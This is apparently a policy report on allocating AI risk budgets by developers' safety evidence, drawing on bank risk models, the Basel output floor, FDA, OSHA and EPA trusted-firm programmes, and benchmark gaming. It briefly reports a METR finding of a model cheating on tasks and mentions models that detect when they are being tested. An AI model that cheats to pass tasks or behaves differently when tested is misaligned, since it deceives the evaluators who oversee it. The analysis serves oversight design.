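The approved portfolios had lower risk estimates but were not safer. Between 2008 and 2012, their average estimated default risk was 1.8 per cent, but 2.1 to 3.0 per cent of the loans defaulted each year. In the portfolios awaiting approval, the average estimate was 2.6 per cent, and 1.9 to 2.6 per cent of the loans defaulted each year. Banks also charged higher interest in the approved portfolios, 8.8 per cent compared with 7.9, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

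The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. The table divides the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups.

| Estimated default risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, from estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
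| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. Banks short of capital also gave lower default estimates for the same company than banks with plenty.

A recession during the study is unlikely to explain why defaults exceeded estimates, because it should have affected the unapproved portfolios too. Nor is the explanation simply that supervisors approved bad models early, since the approved models were slightly better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. They ranked borrowers well but predicted too little risk. A regulator dividing an AI risk budget would need both the ranking and the level of risk to be right.

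Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio gained approval. The problem was with new loans. In 2009, banks underestimated the risk of loans issued in the year after the reform by 0.8 percentage points more than the risk of loans issued in the year before it. One possible explanation is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that no supervisor could check, such as doubts about a company's managers. Behn and colleagues see a resemblance to Goodhart's law, though they acknowledge other interpretations are possible.

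The banks with internal models then increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. An AI developer that understated its risk would likewise be allowed to grow more.

### The floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, limited how much a bank can gain from its models. Its rule, the output floor, applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets:

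risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (72.5% × the standard figure)

Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, work through the committee's example. A bank's approved methods give 76 and the standard approach gives 140. The floor is 72.5 per cent of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. With an 8 per cent requirement, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, still below the 11.2 it would need under the standard approach alone.

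Supervisors had already tried inspecting the models individually. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank's largest supervisory project produced over 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets for the models it reviewed by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent. Arnal and Lannoo report that large differences between banks remained afterwards, and this is their main argument for a limit on the total.

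The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that banks cannot reliably model some assets that rarely default. The reform therefore removed or restricted the use of internal models for several types of exposure. By the same reasoning, a regulator should be wary of letting a developer's own risk model determine its allowance, because an AI catastrophe is much rarer than a corporate default.

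The floor has also come under political pressure before taking full effect. The EU set it at 50 per cent in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with some exceptions until at least the end of 2032. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that it would eventually raise European banks' risk charges by 8 per cent on average. In a 2026 consultation, the European Commission asked whether to lower the percentage or make the exceptions permanent. Permanent exceptions would give banks the largest reduction by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

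*Europe's next chore* recounts that American negotiators insisted on a floor in 2017. In March 2026, however, US regulators proposed rules without one. Arnal and Lannoo argue that this is a poor precedent for Europe because the American plan also removes most internal models for the largest banks, leaving less for a floor to limit. Banks would still keep their models for trading risk, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the omission of a floor there led to calls for similar treatment in Europe.

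### Injury records

Employers who reward workers for low injury rates create a simpler version of the same problem, since a worker can help colleagues earn a bonus by not reporting an injury. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers at three industrial plants for *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 per cent had lost working time or needed lighter duties because of one. Workers feared reprisals and did not want to lose their usual jobs. Managers pursuing a goal of no reported injuries had also made reporting harder.

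The evidence on rewards themselves is weaker. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed research on safety incentives and found only two studies of their effect on injury reporting, neither of which detected a relationship. But experts and industry officials told the office that rewarding low injury rates can discourage workers from reporting injuries. The plant survey shows that official records can miss most injuries, but it can't separate the effect of rewards from the effects of fear or habit.

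An AI developer's incident log can become less reliable when the developer's allowance depends on it, because the people who notice a problem often work for the company whose allowance would shrink. A regulator that counted incidents against a developer might receive fewer reports even if the number of incidents didn't fall.

### Problems with AI benchmarks

Developers already compete on public benchmarks, though no allowance depends on them yet. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of many language models, then compared it with the models' results on safety tests. Many safety scores rose with capability and with the computing power used in training. On such a test, a developer could look safer by building a larger model, and the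 merit-share rule would then give the largest allowances to the most capable systems. On other tests, such as those of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models appeared more dangerous.

Models may also have seen the questions before, which is called *contamination*. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a popular public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of this. Contamination therefore affects developers unequally, which is a serious fault in a test used to divide a budget between them.

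Some tests contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked from a widely used exam for language models. A model that had memorised the official answers would score higher than one that knew the subject.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the best score will be about two standard deviations above the average. On a safety test with a standard error of 3 points, publishing only the best score would add roughly 6 points, even though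 the model would be no safer.

Scoring rules can matter even more than the choice of version. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that one model's horizon was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they didn't. A company would prefer the higher figure for advertising, but the lower one if its allowance shrinks as its models become more capable. A regulator would have to set the scoring rule before seeing the results, and should probably record cheating separately, because a model that cheats to finish a task may be dangerous for that reason alone.

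### Tests, evaluators and floors

Hidden tests prevent developers from rehearsing the exact questions. They work best against contamination, but each test is hard to reuse. When a regulator runs a test on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to read the questions in its logs. Rotating the tests solves this, but scores from different years may then not be comparable. Repeating some old questions in each new test would help with comparison, provided those questions had stayed secret. Secrecy does not help with risks that no test covers or with models that detect when they are being tested.

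There is stronger evidence for choosing who pays the evaluators. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The new auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

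The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much independent payment would achieve without rechecks. Rechecking is also easier for smoke than for AI risk, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. An independent evaluator of an AI model would still depend on the developer for access and might hope to work there one day.

A floor limits how much a developer can gain from a good score, whatever the reason for the score. Suppose a standard table assigns developer A a risk intensity of 0.8, while A's own evidence indicates 0.4. If no developer may claim less than 72.5 per cent of its standard figure, A must use 0.58. Under the scaled uniform benchmark rule, its allowance of 50 then permits 86 units of output instead of 125. If A's true intensity is 1.2, as in the previous section's example, and the floor does not affect B and C, the total risk is 153 instead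 of 200, a large improvement but still well above the budget of 100.

A floor reduces output by 39 units whenever A's evidence is right. It shares a drawback with broad tiers, since A would gain nothing from lowering its intensity below 0.58. Setting a floor also requires a standard figure. Banks had fixed risk weights long before they had internal models, but AI regulators have no equivalent.

Mehta proposes using written rules to assign each system's autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would arrive at the same values. Developers would publish the resulting standard figure beside their own. Outsiders could audit both, and developers would face penalties for material misreporting. Auditors could use large gaps between the two figures to decide where to look. But his scores leave out the likelihood of damage, which a developer could still understate.

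### When misreporting pays

Audits and penalties work together. If misreporting brings a gain *G*, and the developer pays a penalty *F* when the regulator discovers it, with probability *q*, then misreporting doesn't pay when

*q* × *F* > *G*

The probability *q* is the chance that a developer is audited multiplied by the chance that an audit uncovers a false report. If a regulator audits a third of developers each year at random, and an audit uncovers 30 per cent of false reports, *q* is 10 per cent. Random selection stops developers from preparing only for the years when they expect an audit, but it can't compensate for audits that miss most false reports.

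Suppose each unit of output earns $100 million a year, and developer C reports an intensity of 0.5 when the truth is 1.0. Under the scaled uniform rule, its allowance stays at 20 but its permitted output doubles from 20 to 40. C gains $2 billion a year, so if the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter this. The merit-share rule rewards safety most strongly and needs the largest penalties. Under that rule, C's output would rise from about 10 to 37, and the penalty would have to exceed $27 billion.

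At the same detection rate, the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB-53 would deter a company only if it stood to gain less than $100,000. Raising fines eventually stops working, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. The rising penalties in Christoph's scheme would help against repeat offenders, but one false report could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If *q* is 50 per cent, a fine above $4 billion would deter C under the uniform rule. The regulator could also suspend C's permission to operate. C's honest output earns $2 billion a year, so to deter it a suspension would have to last more than ten years at a 10 per cent detection rate, or more than two years at 50 per cent. A developer that expects the race to be over within two years would care little about the later years of a suspension.

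The condition also assumes that a regulator can prove misreporting. Penalties would work against a developer that deleted an incident report or lied about which model it had tested. They would have done little about the German banks if the cause was loan officers leaving out their doubts, since no record would show what someone chose not to write down. Fines for concealment can also discourage a developer from investigating, because it can't conceal a danger it hasn't found. A regulator would therefore need to require certain investigations as well as honest reports of their results.

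Rewards for disclosure address this directly. A developer that receives a benefit worth *D* for reporting a newly discovered danger does better by disclosing when *qF* + *D* > *G*. In C's case, a benefit of $1.6 billion would reduce the necessary fine from $20 billion to $4 billion. The benefit should not be permission to keep taking the risk. A regulator could pay part of the cost of repairs while making the developer cut its output immediately, or it could promise not to punish the developer for earlier reports made in good faith.

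If rewards for reporting faults are generous, a developer could profit by releasing a carelessly built model and earning credit for reporting its faults. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a similar story, possibly legendary, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. Keeping the reward below the developer's loss from the fault would remove most of the developer's temptation, but the regulator would then rely more heavily on detection and fines.

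## Programmes that relax oversight for trusted firms

Rewards for disclosure encourage companies to report their own problems. Some regulators have offered a larger reward by promising fewer checks to companies with good safety practices. Three American programmes tried this for medical software, workplace safety and pollution. Each had to decide which companies deserved more freedom and when to take it back, though none divided up a risk budget.

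### Appraising a company instead of its products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally decides whether a medical device is safe and effective before a company may sell it. The law behind this system dates from 1976 and suits physical equipment better than software, which developers change every few weeks or months. In July 2017 the FDA began testing an alternative called *precertification*, in which it would examine how a company develops and monitors its software and, if the company did this well, review its products lightly or not at all. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019).

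Under the plan in the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a company had to pass an *excellence appraisal* to enter the programme. Officials would judge the company against five principles, including product quality. They would look at its processes, tools and culture, and at how it handled changes to software already in use. Each company would choose the activities and measurements that best showed its quality. The FDA did not intend the appraisal as an audit or a search for violations.

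A company that passed would reach one of two levels. At Level 1 it could sell certain lower-risk software without review, even with little or no experience selling such products. Level 2 would require a proven record and extend the exemption to certain moderate-risk software. All other products would get a shorter review than usual. In return, the company would monitor its products in use and send the FDA regular summaries of its measurements, perhaps every quarter. The FDA did not plan to publish these summaries.

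Some measures in the FDA's examples reflected commercial success as much as safety. One company tracked how quickly it brought changes to market and whether users' comments about new features were mostly positive, though patients may like an app that gives them wrong diagnoses. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that companies often measured usability and how promptly they dealt with safety risks, but that measures of benefit to health were harder to find.

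The FDA never awarded either level, and every product in the pilot still went through ordinary review. The pilot could therefore test whether officials were able to appraise a company and use the result, but not whether a precertified company would stay safe with less supervision.

### Why short summaries raised more questions

The first test used applications that the FDA had already reviewed. Staff wrote a mock appraisal summary, based on visits to companies and public comments, and combined it with extracts from each application. Experienced reviewers then judged whether this was enough to make a decision. In mid-2019 the FDA reported that the reviewers generally thought it was, but did not say how many took part or whether their decisions would have matched the original ones.

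The FDA's later account, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), was less favourable. It describes appraisals as useful to reviewers either as a brief statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without looking further, or as a detailed report that they could study alongside the product. High-level summaries between these extremes worked worst and prompted more questions than they answered, particularly among reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

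This may be because the reviewer has to decide whether a particular product works. Suppose a company applies to sell an app that detects irregular heartbeats, and the summary says that the company tests its software thoroughly. The reviewer wants to know whether the tests included patients with pacemakers and how often the app raised false alarms. An ordinary application would have contained the test documents. The summary replaces them with someone else's opinion, which she can't check but is still responsible for relying on. It doesn't give her the evidence, as a detailed report would, or relieve her of that responsibility, as a bare certificate would.

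*FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) points out that writing the detailed report could be as much work as preparing the documents it was supposed to replace.

A safety score for an AI developer is also a summary. A regulator can use it in an allocation formula without further information, but an official deciding whether to approve a particular model will want to see the tests it is based on.

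Reviewers also differed in what information they needed to reach a result comparable to normal review, as the FDA found when it hid parts of the software documentation in a later exercise. This made the pilot harder to judge, because the FDA was trying to show that precertification was equivalent to normal review, which was itself inconsistent. Lenz notes that the industry had complained about this inconsistency for years.

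### Too few products and incompatible data

For the second test, the FDA planned to run both kinds of review side by side on new applications, but few suitable products were available. It had limited the pilot to nine companies because a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more companies the same questions. It had also limited formal use of the new approach to De Novo, a legal route for new types of device. These limits kept the FDA from trying precertification on a broad sample of products. The conditions it sets when it authorises a product through De Novo also apply to equivalent products from other manufacturers, so it couldn't confine the consequences to the companies that had volunteered.

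The companies' data were also hard to compare. The FDA identified 250 indicators and metrics from the pilot, public comments and published research, and sorted the common ones into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. But it could not demand more information than the law already required, and it struggled to harmonise the data companies chose to provide. A company that reports 40 defects because it counts every fault may be doing better than one that reports 10 but counts only faults that reach patients.

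The programme's design caused part of this problem. The FDA let companies choose their own measurements, and it began the appraisals without fixed criteria because it did not want to constrain the process too early. It later acknowledged that the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. A regulator dividing a risk budget would need comparable data even more, because an error in one developer's favour would reduce the others' allowances.

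The appraisals were practical to carry out. Each took a team of at least five specialists three or four days, and the FDA later found that it could do much of the work remotely. It also learned more from data on how a company's processes performed over time than from written procedures alone. This is a reason not to judge AI developers only by their published safety policies.

Levels 1 and 2 were supposed to exempt some devices from review on the basis of an appraisal. But the FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

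The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, saying the approach was impractical under existing law and asking for new legislation. A new law could have let the agency require standard data and recruit more companies, but the agency would still have needed to check whether a well-run company's next product worked.

### Fewer inspections for safe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Individual worksites, rather than whole companies, join the programs. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how OSHA chose and supervised the participating worksites.

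According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a site that wants to join needs committed managers, involved workers, safety training, and a system for finding and controlling hazards, all in place for at least a year. It must have no wilful violations in the past three years, and its injury and illness rates must be below the industry average. Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days checking the site, with help from trained volunteers from other member sites.

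A site can pass the comparison with its industry even if its injury rate is above the industry's three-year average, because it can compare its own three-year average with the highest of the industry's last three yearly averages. If those were 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 injuries per 100 full-time workers, the industry's three-year average would be 3.6, but a site with an average of 3.8 would pass. OSHA relaxed the rule in 2008 to help members meet it.

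Members are exempt from routine inspections, though OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Sites at the top level, called Star, can stay in the programme indefinitely, and OSHA re-evaluates them only every three to five years. Between evaluations, it relies mainly on members' annual self-evaluations.

The programme grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. OSHA gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members, so the offices that screened applicants were also under pressure to admit them.

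OSHA's main evidence of success was that members' injury rates were about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. GAO doubted the accuracy of the underlying figures. It found that the rates members reported differed from those OSHA found on its visits at 35 per cent of the sampled sites with data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some workers also told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to discourage them from reporting injuries.

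### Members that stayed in after deaths and violations

GAO looked at what OSHA did after workers died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) examined 79 members that OSHA had cited for serious violations between October 2008 and September 2012, after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals.

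| Outcome | 30 sites with deaths (GAO) | 79 sites with serious violations (inspector general) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with no immediate change of status | 17 | 55 |
| Conditional membership | 5 | 2 |
| Left or was about to leave | 5 | 22 |
| Review not yet complete | 3 | none |

One site that kept its membership had three fatal accidents in about five years. Another remained at Star level after OSHA found seven serious violations connected with a death. The membership files contained no record of what regional officials had done about any of the 30 sites, so GAO reconstructed their actions from interviews and inspection records.

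A well-run site can still have a fatal accident. But after the 79 citations, OSHA did not investigate why its own evaluations had missed the problems. It visited, or planned to visit or inspect, only about a third of the sites.

The inspector general also found that 157 members, 9 per cent of the total, had injury rates above their industry average. Under OSHA's rules, a large site could exceed the average for three years before officials had to act, and a small site for four. The site then had another two years to improve. A small site could therefore keep its exemption from routine inspections for six years with an above-average injury rate.

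OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors, and that most members had exemplary safety systems. OSHA had a reasonable statistical case for averaging injury rates over several years. Suppose sites with 100 workers average three injuries a year across an industry, but some have a true average of two and others four, and injuries happen independently. The table gives the chance that OSHA would wrongly place a site above or below the industry average.

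| Type of site | Based on one year | Based on three years |
|---|---|---|
| Safer site that fails to get below the average | 32% | 15% |
| More dangerous site that gets below the average | 24% | 16% |

Three years of data make both errors less common. That is a reason to wait before judging a site, but not a reason for OSHA to suspend routine inspections in the meantime. OSHA could have kept the site in the programme and inspected it more often.

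Even the data for this calculation were unreliable. The inspector general checked 63 evaluations and found that 60 per cent of the injury rates differed from other records by more than half. The auditors had not chosen the 63 at random, so the overall proportion may be different. OSHA also kept membership data in at least 11 databases with conflicting member counts.

Later audits looked at deaths that OSHA might not have connected with the programme. A contractor's employee can die at a member's site without appearing in the member's injury figures. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) called for better data on such cases. The auditors followed up 23 deaths and catastrophes involving contract workers, according to Safety+Health's *VPP and contract workers*.

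OSHA tightened some rules in response to criticism. Since May 2013 it has had to mark a member as inactive within ten days when a death or catastrophe leads to an inspection. The programme still had nearly 1,900 sites at the start of 2026, and its supporters hoped Congress would vote on a bill to make it permanent, according to BIC Magazine's *The future of OSHA's cooperative programs*.

OSHA has continued to expand this cooperative approach. In March 2026 it introduced a three-step programme for employers that want to improve their safety systems, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Debuts Safety Champions Program for Employers* (2026). In June it aligned the Voluntary Protection Programs with its general recommendations for employers, a change the members' association welcomed, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection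 Programs* (2026).

### The EPA's Performance Track

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a similar scheme, the National Environmental Performance Track, in 2000. To join, a facility needed a working system for managing its environmental effects, a good record of obeying the law, and specific commitments to do better than the law required. Most facilities made four commitments for a three-year period and reported on their progress every year. In return, the EPA publicly recognised participating facilities, made them a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some administrative rules, such as by allowing more time to store hazardous waste without a permit.

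In 2007 the EPA's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. This is a weak result for a programme that claimed to recognise leaders, but it is compatible with members meeting about half of their commitments. If a facility makes four commitments and has an even chance of meeting each one independently, it has only a 6 per cent chance of meeting all four, and two out of 30 is about 7 per cent.

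The inspector general also found that most of the sampled members did better than their industry on compliance and toxic releases, but some did worse. The weaker members made the EPA's endorsement less valuable for everyone, because outsiders could not tell from membership alone whether a facility did better or worse than its industry.

The EPA closed the programme in 2009 under a new administration. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who study regulation, examined it in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), using case studies and a survey of facilities inside and outside the programme. They found little support for the EPA's claim that the programme had attracted the top environmental performers. Members stood out more for their interest in working with government and local communities. A voluntary programme may therefore select companies that like dealing with regulators, which may not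 be the safest ones.

### Safer members and safer programmes

Even accurate figures showing that members are safer would not show that a programme made them safer. Suppose an industry has 100 worksites, of which twenty have an injury rate of 2.0 and eighty have a rate of 4.5, so the average is 4.0. If the twenty safest sites join a programme that has no effect, its members will have injury rates 50 per cent below the industry average, the same figure that OSHA cited as evidence of success.

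This explanation is plausible because OSHA requires a site to have a low injury rate and a year of good safety management before it can join. In testimony to Congress, Barab (2012) attributed members' excellent rates to their injury prevention programmes and to cooperation between workers and managers, both of which a site must have before it becomes a member. Preparing to apply may still lead some sites to improve, but comparing members with the industry average would not show how many did.

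Following the same sites over time does not fully solve the problem. Injury rates may fall across the whole industry because of new machinery. A site may also qualify after a few lucky years and then return to its usual rate, which would make the programme look harmful.

GAO criticised OSHA for never comparing members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA did commission a survey from the polling company Gallup, but only 34 per cent of members completed the questionnaire. Gallup did not verify the answers or account for other influences on injury rates, and GAO judged the findings unreliable.

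OSHA could have made a better comparison by using sites in the queue to join the programme. In one region, applications waited an average of 687 days before officials began to process them. Sites in the queue had also chosen to apply, so they probably resembled new members more closely than the average workplace did. If OSHA had measured injuries in the same way in both groups, a difference that appeared only after admission would have been reasonable evidence of an effect. The comparison would still have missed improvements that sites made before applying, and OSHA would have had to exclude members that would have failed the test if they had been in the queue.

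A programme that only selects safer sites, without making them safer, can still be useful to a regulator. If members are safer and stay safe without routine inspections, OSHA can send its inspectors to more dangerous sites. But OSHA would need to know what happens when it stops inspecting a site, and it can't learn that from members' past injury rates.

The same distinction applies to the two arguments for performance-based risk allowances. The first is that moving activity towards safer developers produces more output from a fixed risk budget. This holds even if no developer improves, so it depends only on identifying the safer developers accurately. The second is that allowances encourage safety work, which requires developers to change their behaviour, and none of these three programmes provides good evidence of that.

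### Regulating AI developers as companies

Some proposals for AI also focus on the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large developers, identified for instance by their yearly spending on AI research, rather than to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

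Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee, aren't tied to any single model. A regulator that supervises the whole company can deal with these directly. They want company-level rules to have the leading role but leave room for rules about models and their uses.

FDA officials could assess a company's development processes once and use the findings for several products, but they still needed separate evidence on how each product performed. That experience supports a similar division for AI, in which a regulator could assess a developer's security and incident reporting at company level while testing each new model's capabilities and safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about which companies the law should cover, so it does not support exempting a well-run company's models from testing.

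### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise private organisations to set standards and certify developers that choose to take part. As a reward, a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Private certifiers might be able to hire specialists and update their standards faster than a government agency could.

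The certifiers would also have a reason to be lenient, because developers could choose between them. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest when the plants they inspected paid them. Under Ball's proposal, the government would have to detect lax certifiers and withdraw their authorisation, which would require some of the expertise it hoped to get from the private sector.

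Legal protection also removes a financial incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping a customer cause $20 billion of damage, and a court would make the developer pay for all of it. The developer's expected cost is $20 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk saves the developer $10 million a year, so it is worth buying for $5 million a year. If certification protects the developer from the whole claim, the safeguard saves it nothing, and the developer has a financial reason to buy it only if the certifier requires it. The certifier's standards therefore have to reduce risk at least as much as the threat of lawsuits they replace.

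A company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit already gives it too little reason to prevent disasters that would cause far more damage than that. Protecting a developer from such claims would weaken its incentive less, but the protection would also be worth less to the developer. Ball's reward is therefore probably strongest for harms well below the catastrophic level that a risk budget is meant to limit.

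California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, began as a similar proposal. Under an early version from 2025, the state's attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could then have used the certificate in its defence. Legislators amended the bill after its introduction, so the signed law may not give certified developers the same defence.

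Certification gives a developer a specific benefit in court only if the final statute provides one. A complete defence would defeat a claim once the developer had shown that its system was certified. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, which is weaker, the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. If the statute provides neither, a developer could still offer its certificate as evidence of care under ordinary negligence law, as companies already do with other safety standards, but the court could give it little weight.

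Protection from lawsuits also differs from a risk allowance because it doesn't determine how much a developer may do. Two certified companies would get the same protection even if one ran ten times as many copies of its model. A developer wouldn't gain more protection by becoming much safer than the certifier required. Total risk could still grow as certified developers expanded, as it could under a limit on risk intensity alone.

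## The cost of proving safety and who can pay it

Any reward for safety evidence, whether legal protection or a larger allowance, favours developers that can afford to produce the evidence. Much of the cost is fixed, because a developer has to hire specialists, build tests and write a safety case for a new model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million.

Suppose a small developer has $500 million in yearly revenue and a large one has $50 billion. A $50 million safety case would cost the small developer 10 per cent of its revenue and the large one 0.1 per cent. If each unit of output earns $100 million a year, the safety case would cost the small developer $10 million per unit and the large one $100,000.

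### How a lead compounds

Suppose a regulator lets any developer with a new safety case increase its output by 20 per cent, and a quarter of the extra revenue is profit. The safety case pays for itself within a year if

revenue × 20% × 25% > $50 million

so a developer needs revenue of more than $1 billion. The large developer gains $2.5 billion in profit, while the small one would gain $25 million, half of what it spent. If the large developer produces a safety case every year and the small one never does, the large one's revenue reaches about $124 billion after five years. Its lead grows from 100 times the small developer's revenue to about 250 times. Under a fixed risk budget, the gap could widen further, because the large developer's extra allowance has to come from somebody else.

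The large developer's safety case would probably cost more, since its models are likely to be more capable and have more uses. But it would have to cost 100 times as much as the small developer's to remove the large developer's advantage. The small developer's best hope is long-lasting permission. If it could keep the extra output for three years, it would earn $75 million, and an investor might lend it the money for the safety case. Frequent releases make the loan riskier because each new model needs new evidence.

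Fewer than 3 per cent of the German banks in Behn and colleagues' sample applied to use their own risk models, and those banks then expanded their lending faster than the rest. The study did not test whether cost kept the other banks from applying, and some may have had little to gain from it.

Economic theory also suggests that safety rules can drive companies out of the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. A minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but a strict one reduces profits and may cause the provider to leave. The paper's main economic model has only one provider, so it can't show whether small providers would leave before large ones. It covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, and excludes catastrophic risk.

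### Safety, documentation and experience

A developer can get a high safety score because its systems are safer, better documented, or tested for longer, but only safer systems use less of the risk budget.

Audits can easily reward documentation rather than safety. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) predicts that outside reviewers will make companies follow their own safety policies more closely. That is useful, but a company can follow a weak policy. A company with a large compliance department can also document precautions that a smaller rival takes but doesn't record.

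Differences in the amount of testing can distort the comparison even more. Suppose a small developer's model fails dangerously once in a million runs, and a large developer's more capable model fails once in 100,000. The small developer can afford 300 test runs and the large one 30,000, and neither sees a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the small developer has shown a failure rate below 1 in 100 and the large one a rate below 1 in 10,000. A regulator that used these upper bounds would treat the small developer's model as 100 times more dangerous per run, although it is ten times safer.

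Small developers are not always safer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. A regulator therefore needs some evidence from every developer, and it should record the amount of testing separately from the results.

### What assurance costs

Automated tests are the cheapest evidence. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely AI agents handle everyday tasks, ran seven models about 1,000 times each and estimated the total cost of model access at $1,500, though the prices and usage it lists come to about $2,400. At the listed prices, 30,000 runs of the most expensive model would cost about $32,000.

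Benchmarks with longer tasks cost more to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent through a set of public benchmarks. For some models, a single coding benchmark costs thousands of dollars, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Developers may repeat such tests dozens of times while building a system, *EarlyEval* (2026) notes. These costs strain university researchers' budgets but would hardly matter to a company that can train a frontier model.

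Realistic tests of dangerous abilities can cost millions of dollars. The testing company EquiStamp got a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Forty of them would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran the test, and the testers would have to replace any flaw that became public.

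Specialists' time is also expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies but does not plan to sell them, wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would cost about $930,000 for its four months. A think tank's budget is only a rough guide to an auditor's fees, and this estimate leaves out computing and the time of OpenAI's own staff. It still suggests that $50 million is far too high for a single audit of that size. A full safety case could cost much more because it also draws on the developer's own tests and safeguards, but developers do not publish the total.

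Official estimates of compliance costs are not much help. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examines a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The government expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists assumed for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,500. Industry groups said the estimate of hours was far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Neither side had measured what companies spend. Rinehart checked the hours by asking three chatbots, which gave figures from 280 to 1,140 for the first year, and he acknowledges that such estimates are not definitive.

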